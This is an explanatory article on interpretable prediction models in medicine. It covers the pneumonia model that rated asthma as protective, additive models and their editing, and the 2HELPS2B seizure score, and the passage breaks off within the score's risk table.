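# Interpretable models for high-stakes prediction in medicine and science

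## What an interpretable model is and why people want one

A predictive model uses known facts about a case to estimate something unknown. In medicine the case is usually a patient, and the known facts, called features, include things like age, blood pressure and past illnesses. The model estimates either a quantity or the probability of an event, such as a cancer returning within 12 months. Developers traditionally wrote clinical models as regression equations, which in their simplest form multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. As Riley, Archer and colleagues note in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (2024), developers now increasingly use machine learning, where a program fits a more flexible formula to past cases. Scientists use the same methods to make predictions about galaxies, cells and clouds.

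Using such a model is high-stakes when a wrong answer can seriously harm someone. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives examples in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018): people wrongly denied parole, and pollution models that rated badly polluted air as safe to breathe. Governments have tried to define such uses more exactly. The test in the US Office of Personnel Management's (OPM) *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* is whether the AI output is a principal basis for a decision that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's access to a job. OPM considers that the output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the data and evaluates the logic before adopting the result, which presupposes that the official can evaluate the logic. The European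 Union's AI Act also sorts systems by risk, and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

In science the harm is slower. A model that predicts correctly for the wrong reason can lead researchers to publish a false claim, which other researchers then build on.

### Interpretable models, black boxes and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model is designed so that its intended users can follow how it computes a prediction. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, reprint a small example that predicts stroke within a year for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A program derived the model from the records of 12,586 patients. The whole model is a list of seven if-then rules, and the first rule that matches a patient gives their risk. The first three rules give 58.9% for patients over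 60 with hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body), 47.8% for patients with a cerebrovascular disorder, and 23.8% for patients who have had a transient ischaemic attack, or "mini-stroke". The other four rules cover everyone else. A 66-year-old whose only listed condition is an earlier mini-stroke therefore gets 23.8%, and a nurse can find that number and see where it came from by reading the list.

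Nobody wrote those rules by hand. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe the general recipe, which is to search for the model *f* that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Loss}(f, z_i) + C \cdot \text{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f)$$

Here the *z*s are the *n* training cases, the loss measures how wrong the model is on each, and the penalty grows as the model becomes harder to follow. The constant *C* sets how much the loss must fall to justify each extra unit of penalty. If the loss is the share of cases the model gets wrong, the penalty counts rules, and *C* is 0.01, the search adds a rule only when that rule cuts the training error by at least one percentage point.

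A black box is a model whose reasoning people cannot follow. Rudin writes that a model can be one because it is too complex or because it is secret. A deep neural network, for example, may contain millions of fitted numbers, and a person who can read every one still cannot grasp what they do together. The formula for COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is secret. The score draws on more than 130 inputs. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks COMPAS would be an interpretable model if the company released the formula.

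A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's prediction that a separate method produces afterwards. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, give an example in which the average patient's risk is 10% and one patient's is 15%. The method divides the difference among the features: age adds 2 percentage points, blood pressure adds 4, and current medication subtracts 1. These numbers, called attributions, sum to the five-point difference, but they come from a second calculation and don't show the doctor how the black box works inside. Rudin argues that such explanations are too unreliable for high-stakes decisions, and that people should use interpretable models instead.

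Specialists still divide the field this way. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but point out that nobody knows how to build interpretable versions of many modern systems, including large language models. For these systems, post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

### Interpretable in what sense, and to whom

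The definition above is tidier than common usage. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found researchers using one word for several properties that can come apart:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take the inputs and work through the entire calculation in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input, weight and step has a plain meaning of its own.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure, for instance because they can prove that it settles on a single solution.
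- *Post-hoc interpretability*: the model yields useful explanations after the fact, whether or not anyone understands its workings.

The stroke list has the first two. A linear model with thousands of features can have the second without the first, since each weight has a meaning but there are too many for a person to do the sum. A weight's meaning also depends on which other features are in the model. Lipton notes that in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Lipton concludes that no family of models is inherently interpretable (a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network) and that anyone who calls a model interpretable should state which property they mean. A decade later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models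 by Lipton's three kinds of transparency, and it limits the depth of decision trees in its experiments so that a person can grasp the whole tree at once.

Murdoch and colleagues add that the answer also depends on the problem and the audience. They judge an interpretation by predictive accuracy (how well the model fits the world), descriptive accuracy (how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned), and relevancy (whether the result gives a particular audience insight into a particular problem). A doctor diagnosing one patient wants a different kind of insight from an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race. The stroke list serves a nurse well but would be of little use to a biologist studying how clots form. Interpretability also takes different forms for different data. Using few features usually makes a model of tabular data easier to understand,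 but Rudin and colleagues note that hardly anyone would find an image classifier easier to understand because it used only a few pixels.

The intended reader of an interpretable model can now be an AI agent instead of a person. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, note that AI agents now do much routine data analysis with tools designed for people. They gave a language model only a printed description of a fitted model and tested it with questions, such as what the fitted model would predict for a given input. The interpretability score was the share of correct answers. Coding agents then wrote hundreds of new models, searching for ones that both predicted well and scored well. One of the best passed 71% of the tests and nearly matched the accuracy of TabPFN, a black box that passed 17%. Ordinary linear regression passed 69% but predicted much less well. These scores measure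 what a language model can work out from a text description. The experiment did not test whether a doctor could follow the same models.

### Why people want to inspect a model

Developers usually judge a model by a score computed only from its predictions and the true outcomes. Lipton observes that people ask for interpretability when such a score leaves out something they care about. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls this gap incompleteness. No one can list in advance every situation in which a medical system might fail, or define "fair" or "knowledge" completely in a formula. Since no one can test for these things exhaustively, people fall back on reading the model.

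The simplest reason to want an interpretable model is to catch errors before anyone relies on it. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to interpret the results improved performance far more, because it revealed faults in the data and false assumptions about how they had arisen, which the team could fix before training again. This is one researcher's account of one project, but the same process applies generally.

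Experts may also want to correct a model, or overrule it when they know something it does not take into account. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so a judge has to factor that in, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS leaves it out. Similarly, a doctor has to factor in relevant information that is missing from the patient's record.

Designers can use existing knowledge when they build a model as well. For example, cloud and ice look alike in satellite pictures of the Arctic. Murdoch and colleagues describe a team that talked with climate scientists and devised three simple features, which let a very simple classifier tell the two apart with high accuracy. Designers can also build a known fact directly into a model, for example by preventing the predicted risk from falling as a certain feature rises.

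Another benefit is faster prediction, according to Singh, Nasseri and Yu (2022) in *imodels*. Their example, a model of diabetes risk, only has to add up contributions from three features. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) adds that simple models are easier to maintain, because they need little new data when the patients or the practice of medicine change, while large models take a lot of resources to recalibrate.

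Accountability matters both to the person who makes a decision and to the person it affects. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) stresses that the clinician is responsible for the decision, and so the clinician needs reasons to check against clinical knowledge. Rudin uses COMPAS, whose formula is secret, to show why accountability matters to defendants. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains no mistake is 0.99 to the power of 130, or about 27%. Nearly three in four forms would then contain an error, and a defendant could hardly tell whether it had affected the result.

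In science, understanding may be the whole aim. *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations* (Ha, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes fields "where interpretation is the goal itself". For example, a cosmologist may want a prediction mainly for what it reveals about the universe. Lipton cautions that models of this kind learn associations, and a third factor may cause both of the associated variables. A readable model therefore supplies hypotheses that still need to be tested by experiment.

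Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners what they had wanted from explanations in a recent project, allowing several answers. Twenty named understanding patterns in data, 20 named trust, 18 named debugging and only three named complying with regulations. This suggests that the demand comes mostly from people's own work and not from the law, though the sample is small and people who like these tools were probably more likely to respond. Rudin and colleagues object that an interpretable model does not create trust but lets people decide whether to trust it, and people may well decide not to once they see the model.

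Some of these reasons require a view of the whole model, and others only an explanation of one prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesize that scientific understanding and the search for bias need the whole model, while justifying a particular decision needs only the reasons for that decision. Catching errors before use also takes the whole model, because the patients whose cases would reveal those errors have not been seen yet. So does correcting a rule or building in knowledge, since a change affects everyone the rule covers. A doctor answering for one treatment, or a patient contesting it, needs only an accurate explanation of that single prediction. Speed requires neither kind of view, because it comes from the model's small size. There are exceptions to this division. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) reports that discovery mostly relies on a view of the whole model,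 but that explanations of part of the data increasingly help with findings about subgroups.

### Three measures of predictive performance

To know how much worse a model predicts when people must be able to inspect it, one has to measure how well models predict. Suppose a model gives five patients risks of death of 80%, 50%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and the patients at 80% and 40% die.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Two patients who died and three who survived make six pairs, each with one of both. The model ranks the patient who died higher in five of them. In the sixth, it gave 40% to the patient who died and 50% to the one who survived. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

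Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The five risks add up to 2.0 expected deaths and two patients died, so on average this model is well calibrated. A stricter check, which needs many more patients, is whether about 10% of all those given a 10% risk die. Calibration and AUC are independent, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues show in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) by dividing every risk by 100. The ranking, and therefore the AUC, stays the same, but the expected deaths among the five patients fall to 0.02, and a doctor who believed those risks would treat no one. Riley and colleagues found a milder case in practice when they checked a model of death after a heart attack on 38,642 new patients. It had an AUC of 0.81 and good calibration for risks up to 15%, but it overstated risks above 20%.

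The usual measure for models that predict quantities is R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for. Suppose three patients stayed in hospital for 2, 4 and 6 days, and a model predicted 3, 4 and 5. The average stay is 4 days, and the squared distances from it sum to 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. The model's squared errors sum to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so R² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A model that always predicted the average would have an R² of 0.

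### What inspection might cost

The most disputed drawback of interpretable models is lower accuracy. In the experiments of *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917, while an interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature reached 0.900. Rudin and colleagues deny that interpretable models are less accurate in general. There is less dispute that they take more labour to build. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that making an interpretable model match a black box requires subject expertise. Rudin agrees but replies that in high-stakes work an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model.

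High stakes alone don't mean that a model must be interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that aircraft collision avoidance systems need no explanation because people have studied and validated them so thoroughly that they trust their decisions. The same might be true of a medical black box with enough evidence behind it, and Lipton warns that insisting on transparency to win doctors over could work against better care. So for each real case, we need to ask what people gained by being able to inspect the model, how much accuracy they gave up and how much effort it took, and whether other evidence could have served the same purpose.

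## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s a group of doctors and computer scientists, most of them in Pittsburgh, wanted to know which people with pneumonia could safely recover at home. The disease had caused over 900,000 US hospital admissions in 1987, at a cost of more than $3 billion (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*). People with mild cases are more comfortable at home and often safer, since hospitals are dangerous for anyone with a weak immune system. The group planned to have a model estimate each patient's probability of dying, so that doctors could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients.

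The group had records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% died. Doctors narrowed more than 250 recorded findings to 46 features that might bear on survival, including age, other illnesses, blood tests and chest X-ray results. The researchers tried eight methods, building each model on 9,847 patients and testing it on the other 4,352. The methods included a neural network, a program that searched for if-then rules, and logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability.

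*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule-finding program. One of its rules put anyone with a systolic blood pressure below 60 in the high-risk group. Ordinary accuracy was a poor guide for choosing among sets of rules. When the program treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad, its rules classified about 90% of the test patients correctly, but only because they put nearly everyone in the low-risk group, including 422 of the 451 who died. The researchers then made the program count a death in the low-risk group as 30 times worse than a survivor in the high-risk group. The new rules classified 1,521 patients as low-risk, and 15 of them died, which was about the 1% that the doctors on the project considered acceptable.

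### The rule about asthma

The program learned a rule that pneumonia patients who also had asthma were less likely to die. Rich Caruana, then a graduate student working on the neural network, tells the story in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017). The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious risk factor, but when Caruana's team asked them about the rule, they said it was probably a true pattern in the data. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treat them as high-risk, often sending them straight to intensive care. This early, intensive treatment lowered their death rate below that of pneumonia patients in general.

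The doctors' explanation was confounding by treatment. Patients with asthma received better care, which produced a misleading association between asthma and survival. This is very plausible, but the researchers could not check it in the same data because none of the 46 features recorded what treatment a patient received.

The neural network was the most accurate model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the network's AUC was 0.86 on one of the project's datasets, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and that its lead was about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients. The network was a strong candidate for the clinical trial the team was planning, but they rejected it. The rule program had learned the asthma pattern, so the network had surely learned it too and might have led doctors to send people with asthma home.

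The team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in the network, such as leaving patients with asthma out of the training data. But they worried about problems they didn't know about. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment, and the network might have rated pregnancy as protective. Nobody could inspect the network to check. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model also had a negative weight on asthma, but anyone could see the weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

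A gap of 0.09 in AUC is large. However, Cooper and colleagues used the 14,199 patients to measure how many of each model's predicted survivors died, which is closer to the actual decision. The error rates of all eight methods were within 1% of one another, whether a model picked the safest 10% of patients or the safest 60%, so choosing the readable model sacrificed very little accuracy on that measure. The project's later paper, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), still argues for seeking models with the highest possible predictive performance.

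### A model that adds up curves

Caruana and colleagues went back to the same patients two decades later, with a method that was meant to be as readable as logistic regression and as accurate as a black box. Logistic regression has one weight per feature, so if age enters as a number, ten more years add the same amount at 30 as at 80. A generalised additive model, which statisticians invented in the 1980s, has a curve in place of each weight:

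$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{46}(x_{46})$$

Here *p* is the patient's risk of death, and *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds. The constant β₀ is the baseline, and each curve *f* converts the patient's value for one feature into a score. In the pneumonia model, the score for age is about −0.27 up to age 50, reaches zero at about 70, and rises to +0.35 at 86. To predict a patient's risk, one reads a score off each graph, adds the scores to the baseline, and converts the total into a probability.

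A plain sum of curves misses the effects of features in combination, so Caruana and colleagues used an extended model called a GA2M, which adds terms of the form *f*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) for pairs of features. People can view each of these terms as a heat map. After fitting the single-feature curves, the program ranks all possible pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors. The pneumonia model has 46 features and uses ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, which makes 56 graphs in all. In the heat map for age and cancer, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it is highest for the youngest.

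Older additive models used splines, which are smooth curves. The newer ones use boosting, which builds a model out of many small corrections. The best-known version today is the explainable boosting machine, which is part of Microsoft's free InterpretML software. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe how it learns, which for pneumonia would go like this:

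1. Start with flat curves, so that every patient gets the average risk.
2. Subtract each patient's predicted risk from the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). At a predicted risk of 10%, a patient who died has an error of +0.9 and a survivor has one of −0.1.
3. Fit a very small decision tree to these errors using one feature only, such as age. The tree cuts the range of ages into a few intervals and gives each its own correction.
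4. Add a small fraction of those corrections to the age curve.
5. Recalculate the errors, go on to the next feature, and keep cycling through all the features many times.

Each training update changes only one curve, as *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) points out, so the finished model can still be shown as separate graphs. The curves have a staircase shape because they are built from decision trees. The software repeats the whole procedure on random samples of the patients and averages the results, a technique called bagging. Caruana and colleagues used 100 rounds of bagging and drew error bars to show how much each curve varied between rounds.

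On the test patients, the GA2M had an AUC of 0.857. The same model without pairs had 0.854, random forests (a black box that averages many large decision trees) had 0.846, and logistic regression had 0.843. The differences were small, and some of the gain came from the GA2M's detailed curves. Its AUC fell by about 0.01 when the researchers gave it the coarse categories that doctors had drawn up for logistic regression, such as ages 76 to 79. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) later repeated the comparison on five random splits of the same patients in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* and got 0.853 for an explainable boosting machine, 0.845 for random forests and 0.837 for logistic regression. So on these data, at least, using a readable model did not require giving up accuracy.

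### What the curves revealed

The asthma pattern appeared again, in one of the 56 graphs. The researchers also saw two similar patterns that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that, as with asthma, this is because such patients get care earlier and get more of it. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) estimate from the same data that a history of chest pain reduces the odds of death by more than 30%, compared with 20% for asthma and 18% for chronic lung disease. The chest pain pattern, the largest of the three, had gone unnoticed because the rule program happened not to produce a rule about it. Caruana believes that the old neural network had learned this pattern.

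Even a readable term has to be interpreted by someone who knows what the feature recorded. In Cooper and colleagues' list of the 46 variables, "history of chest pain" corresponds to pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that can be a symptom of the pneumonia itself. If that is what the hospitals recorded, the explanation that these patients were already under a doctor's care for their hearts looks weaker, and someone would have to investigate before editing the term.

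Other graphs exposed oddities in how the data had been recorded. The database used zero for both normal and missing values. In the graph for blood urea nitrogen (BUN), a measure of kidney function, patients at zero have a reduced risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. In the heart rate graph, about 91% of patients are at zero and none are between 40 and 120. If a hospital entered a patient's real heart rate of 80, the model would use a part of the curve fitted without any data. The usual test on patients from the same database would not catch this, because their records had the same zeros.

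Developers of a black-box model can look for such things too, but only indirectly. *Leveraging nonlinear relationships and interactions to improve 30-day pneumonia readmission machine learning models* describes a deep neural network in which BUN was a top predictor. To see how the network used BUN, the researchers had to fit a second model to its risk scores. In that model, the scores rose as BUN fell below 10, but the researchers could not read the network's actual function.

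Caruana and colleagues also used a GA2M to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of going home. They trained on 195,901 patients and tested on 100,823 later ones, with 3,956 features each. The GA2M reached an AUC of 0.783, level with boosted trees and ahead of random forests (0.767) and logistic regression (0.752). But its more than 4,000 terms produced too many graphs for anyone to study, so the researchers explained individual predictions by listing the terms that added most to a patient's risk.

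One patient had a 93% predicted risk of readmission. The top four terms all counted earlier inpatient stays: 40 in total, 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three months. Together they added 1.11 to the log-odds, which triples the odds. This kind of explanation is exact, unlike a post-hoc attribution, because the model adds up these same numbers to make its prediction. But it would not have exposed the asthma problem so easily, because a doctor who looks at the top few reasons for one patient's high risk will not see a term that wrongly lowers the risk of others.

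### Changing one term

Because the scores add up on the log-odds scale, it is easy to work out what an edit does. Take a patient whose other features give a risk of 10.9%, the average in the pneumonia data. The odds are 0.109/0.891, or 0.122, and the logarithm of that is −2.10. Suppose the patient has asthma and the asthma score is −0.2, an illustrative value close to what Lengerich and colleagues' 20% implies. The total becomes −2.30, and converting back gives

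$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{2.30}} \approx 9.1\%$$

If an editor sets the asthma score to zero, the prediction goes back to 10.9%, and if the editor sets it to +0.2, the prediction becomes 13.0%. In a hospital that sent home everyone with a risk below 10%, this patient would go home under the original model and stay under either edited one. Setting the score to zero adds more percentage points for sicker patients, for example raising a prediction of 45% to 50%. Predictions for patients without asthma don't change. No one can edit a neural network this precisely, because the effect of asthma is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes.

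A value of zero for asthma would mean that it makes no difference to risk, which the doctors did not believe either. They thought that people with asthma were at higher risk if they did not get prompt care. The right value cannot be calculated from the data, because the hospitals gave nearly all of these patients prompt care.

### An accurate answer to a different question

The model correctly predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often under the care that hospitals gave them. Caruana gives the example of an insurance company that wants to know how many of its pneumonia patients will survive. The asthma term makes the model more accurate for that purpose, so deleting it would be a mistake. The term becomes dangerous only when doctors use the prediction to decide who gets that care.

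*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) attributes the mistake to choosing the wrong target. The team trained its models to predict death under existing care, but wanted to know the risk of death if all patients received care of the same quality. When deciding whether to admit a patient, a doctor would ideally compare the patient's risk at home with their risk in hospital. In an invented example, a patient with asthma has a 9% risk of death in hospital and a 20% risk at home, while a patient without asthma has risks of 11% and 12%. A model trained on hospital deaths would rate the patient with asthma as safer to send home, even though going home would raise that patient's risk by 11 percentage points and the other patient's by only 1.

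Ambrosino and colleagues recognised the general problem in 1995 without the help of a readable model. Their data covered only hospital patients, so they warned that any model built on those data assumes that patients who rarely die in hospital would not die more often at home. They planned to test this assumption on a study that included outpatients. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) describes a rule, developed from the same 14,199 cases, that sorts patients into five risk classes, and reports a similar check on 2,287 inpatients and outpatients. Cooper and colleagues thought that randomised trials would be the best check.

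The asthma story is weaker evidence for interpretable models than people often assume. Careful thought about where the data came from was enough to show that something could go wrong, but not which patients it would affect. From the rule, doctors could see that patients with asthma might have been harmed, and they had a specific pattern to explain. A trial of the neural network might also have revealed the problem, though possibly through the deaths of people with asthma. Observing outpatients is safer but is also confounded, because doctors choose whom to send home.

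Caruana argues that removing asthma from the data does not solve the problem, because other features are correlated with it. In the pneumonia data, wheezing and chronic lung disease are obvious candidates. Retraining without asthma can shift some of its apparent benefit onto them, where it is harder to recognise. Caruana and colleagues note more generally that adding or removing a feature and retraining changes the curves of the remaining features. Caruana advises keeping the problematic feature, letting the model learn the bad pattern in that feature's term, and then editing the term without retraining.

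Setting the asthma term to zero after training is better than deleting the feature, but it may not remove the whole effect. A training program that cycles through all the features divides a shared effect among them, so the curves for wheezing and lung disease may already contain part of asthma's apparent benefit.

Features such as race and sex need similar care. Liyanage and Thayasivam tuned an explainable boosting machine for predicting high incomes so that it would rate more similar shares of men and women as high earners. Sex fell from the fourth most important feature to the tenth, and the AUC barely changed (from 0.929 to 0.928). However, a lower weight on sex does not show that the predictions for men and women became more similar, since the model could have relied more on occupation or working hours instead.

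### Treatment thresholds in the risk curves

Confounding by treatment makes it harder to predict who needs care, but Lengerich and colleagues used it to study the care itself. Doctors often start a treatment when a test result crosses a round number. Without treatment, the risk from failing kidneys should rise smoothly as blood test results get worse. If the risk curve instead drops or bends suddenly at a round number, one possible reason is that patients beyond that point get treatment and those just short of it don't.

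The researchers first looked at the pneumonia data. The risk of death rises steeply as blood urea nitrogen (BUN), a measure of kidney function, goes from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stays level up to 80. Creatinine levels above 5 mg/dL are associated with better survival in these data, even though they mean that the kidneys are working very badly. The researchers then wrote statistical tests to find jumps and peaks in the risk curves and applied them to three versions of one Boston hospital's intensive care records, spanning three decades.

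Some of the oddities faded over the years. In the older records, risk jumps at ages 50, 55 and 60. In the newer ones it rises more smoothly at those ages, although a jump at 80 remains. Other oddities persisted. In all three versions, the risk from high blood sodium falls above 150 mEq/L, the point at which doctors give more water and electrolytes. The peak in risk for creatinine became more pronounced. In the newest version, with 76,540 hospital stays, risk is highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and lower above that, and the use of continuous dialysis increases sharply at 3 and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that patients with moderately high creatinine might benefit from earlier treatment.

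The treatment records support this explanation with evidence beyond the shape of the curve, but they show only that treatment and risk change at similar points, not that one causes the other. Someone on long-term dialysis can have very high creatinine without being acutely ill, and enough such patients would also lower the right-hand end of the curve. Lengerich and colleagues say that prospective studies are needed to establish the cause, and that some jumps may merely reflect a shortage of patients where they occur.

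### Models that fit equally well and disagree

These interpretations depend on the shapes of the curves, and different algorithms often draw different curves from the same data. Chang and colleagues trained additive models with several algorithms on ten datasets. One dataset held records of 6,172 Florida defendants, including whether they had been arrested again. The algorithms had nearly the same AUC on it, between 0.742 and 0.745 for the best six. But a model built from splines showed a strong effect of race, while a version of the boosting machine that updates the most useful feature at each step showed practically none. Someone who saw only the second model could conclude that the data contained no racial bias. Chang and colleagues think it more likely that the model had absorbed the bias through other features that correlate with race.

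They recommend methods that spread effects over many features, as the standard explainable boosting machine does, because these are more likely to reveal a hidden bias. They also found that tree-based models are better at detecting sudden changes. In one set of intensive care data, healthier patients often had no measurement of how well their lungs took up oxygen, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The boosting machine showed a sharp drop in risk at exactly that value. The spline model could not change so sharply, and it understated the risk for patients with a wide range of values around 332.

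The same tendency can mislead. To test which algorithms recover the truth, Chang and colleagues kept the real patients' features but replaced their outcomes with ones generated from known curves. When the true curve for blood pressure was smooth, the tree-based models still put a jump at 225. In the real data, Chang and colleagues had found dips in risk near 175, 200 and 225, and had attributed them to doctors starting treatment at those values. At least the dip near 225 could therefore be partly a product of the method. This is a good reason to examine treatment records as well as curves, as in the work on creatinine.

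Better error bars would help separate real bumps in the model's curves from noise. They usually come from retraining the model many times on random samples, which takes a lot of computing. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) change the training so that the model is a moving average of its trees instead of a sum. This lets them prove what the curves converge to as training continues and calculate the uncertainty with much less computation. Their method should make it easier to tell which features matter, but it will not identify confounding. The apparent benefit of asthma is a real regularity in the hospital data, and more precise statistics would only make it look more certain. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) makes the corresponding point in engineering, that explanations from an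 accurate and transparent model of this type may still not be justifiable to an expert.

### Handing the curves to doctors

Doctors need a way to make repairs that depend on medical knowledge. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets people edit the curves of an additive model on screen. They can drag a section up or down, flatten it, smooth it, or force it to rise steadily. The tool recalculates the model's performance after each change, shows which kinds of patients the change affects, and keeps a history so that people can undo edits.

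A researcher and a doctor used the tool to edit the pneumonia model. They started with age, where the predicted risk dropped suddenly after 100, as if a centenarian were 30 years younger. The drop might have been noise from a handful of patients, or people who reach that age might be unusually robust. The doctor did not want to risk denying these patients care, so the team gave them the same score as slightly younger patients. This change reduced overall accuracy by 0.0004 and affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded in the tool, a disproportionate number of them women. The team also smoothed out a 4.89% jump in the predicted risk of death between ages 86 and 87. Then they set the effect of asthma to zero.

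In a second model, for sepsis in children, a doctor removed several dips in the temperature and breathing-rate curves, fearing that a sick child whose readings fell in a dip might not trigger an alert. The team preferred false alarms to missed cases, so they also left in a suspicious rise in risk at very high blood pressures. They say they would edit differently for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm. The model was trained to predict whether a child had been treated for sepsis, not whether the child had it, so it learned partly from doctors' habits, which smoothing the curves does not correct.

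It is hard to show that such edits improve a model. The test patients received the same care as the training patients, so a model that stops treating asthma as protective should score slightly worse on them, even if it is safer to use. Wang and colleagues accept this and call accuracy on existing data a secondary measure. They planned to follow the edited sepsis model in a large hospital.

They also had seven data scientists try the tool on a model of loan repayment. All seven enjoyed it, though the researchers had recruited them from the online forum for the software that includes the tool. One preferred retraining to editing by hand because it felt more objective. Another worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The exercise gave that worry some support. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt, and five of the seven thought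 this made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one to simplify the curve and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt.

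## The seizure score that doctors add up by hand

Doctors need a computer to add up the scores from the pneumonia model's 56 graphs, but some interpretable models are small enough to memorise. Hospitals use one of them, 2HELPS2B, to help decide how long to monitor patients for seizures with no visible signs.

A seizure is a burst of abnormal electrical activity in the brain, and it doesn't always cause convulsions. A patient who is already confused or in a coma can have seizures for hours without any outward sign, and these seizures can worsen an existing brain injury. Doctors detect them with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The review *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* cites an analysis of more than 20,000 critically ill adults with suspected seizures, in which continuous EEG found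 seizures without convulsions in about 16%.

Continuous EEG is expensive because technicians have to keep readjusting the electrodes, specialists have to read many hours of recordings, and each machine can monitor only one patient at a time. Demand has also grown. Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* that claims for long-term video EEG under Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, rose from 53,000 in 2009 to 115,000 in 2014. Most monitored patients never have a seizure, so doctors need to know when it is safe to stop monitoring.

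The benefit of the long recordings is less clear. In a Swiss trial described in the same review, researchers randomly assigned 364 patients to either 30 to 48 hours of continuous EEG or two 20-minute recordings. Continuous EEG detected more seizures, but six-month mortality was similar in the two groups. *Utility and rationale for continuous EEG monitoring* cites two studies of more than seven million hospital stays in which patients with continuous EEG died less often. But those studies were observational, and doctors choose whom to monitor, so confounding could explain the difference, as it did for asthma.

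### Six items and a table

Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, introduced the score. Its name is also a list of its items:

| Part of the name | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | A periodic or rhythmic pattern that repeats more than twice a second (2 Hz) | 1 |
| E | Epileptiform discharges: isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
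| L | Lateralised periodic discharges or rhythmic delta waves (repeating patterns on one side of the brain), or independent periodic discharges on both sides | 1 |
| P | "Plus" features: extra fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| S | Any earlier seizure | 1 |
| 2B | Brief rhythmic discharges: bursts that resemble a seizure but last less than ten seconds | 2 |

The doctor adds up the points and reads the seizure risk from a second table. Its last row gives the share of patients in the 2017 study who actually had a seizure.

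| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |
| Observed | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% | 92% |

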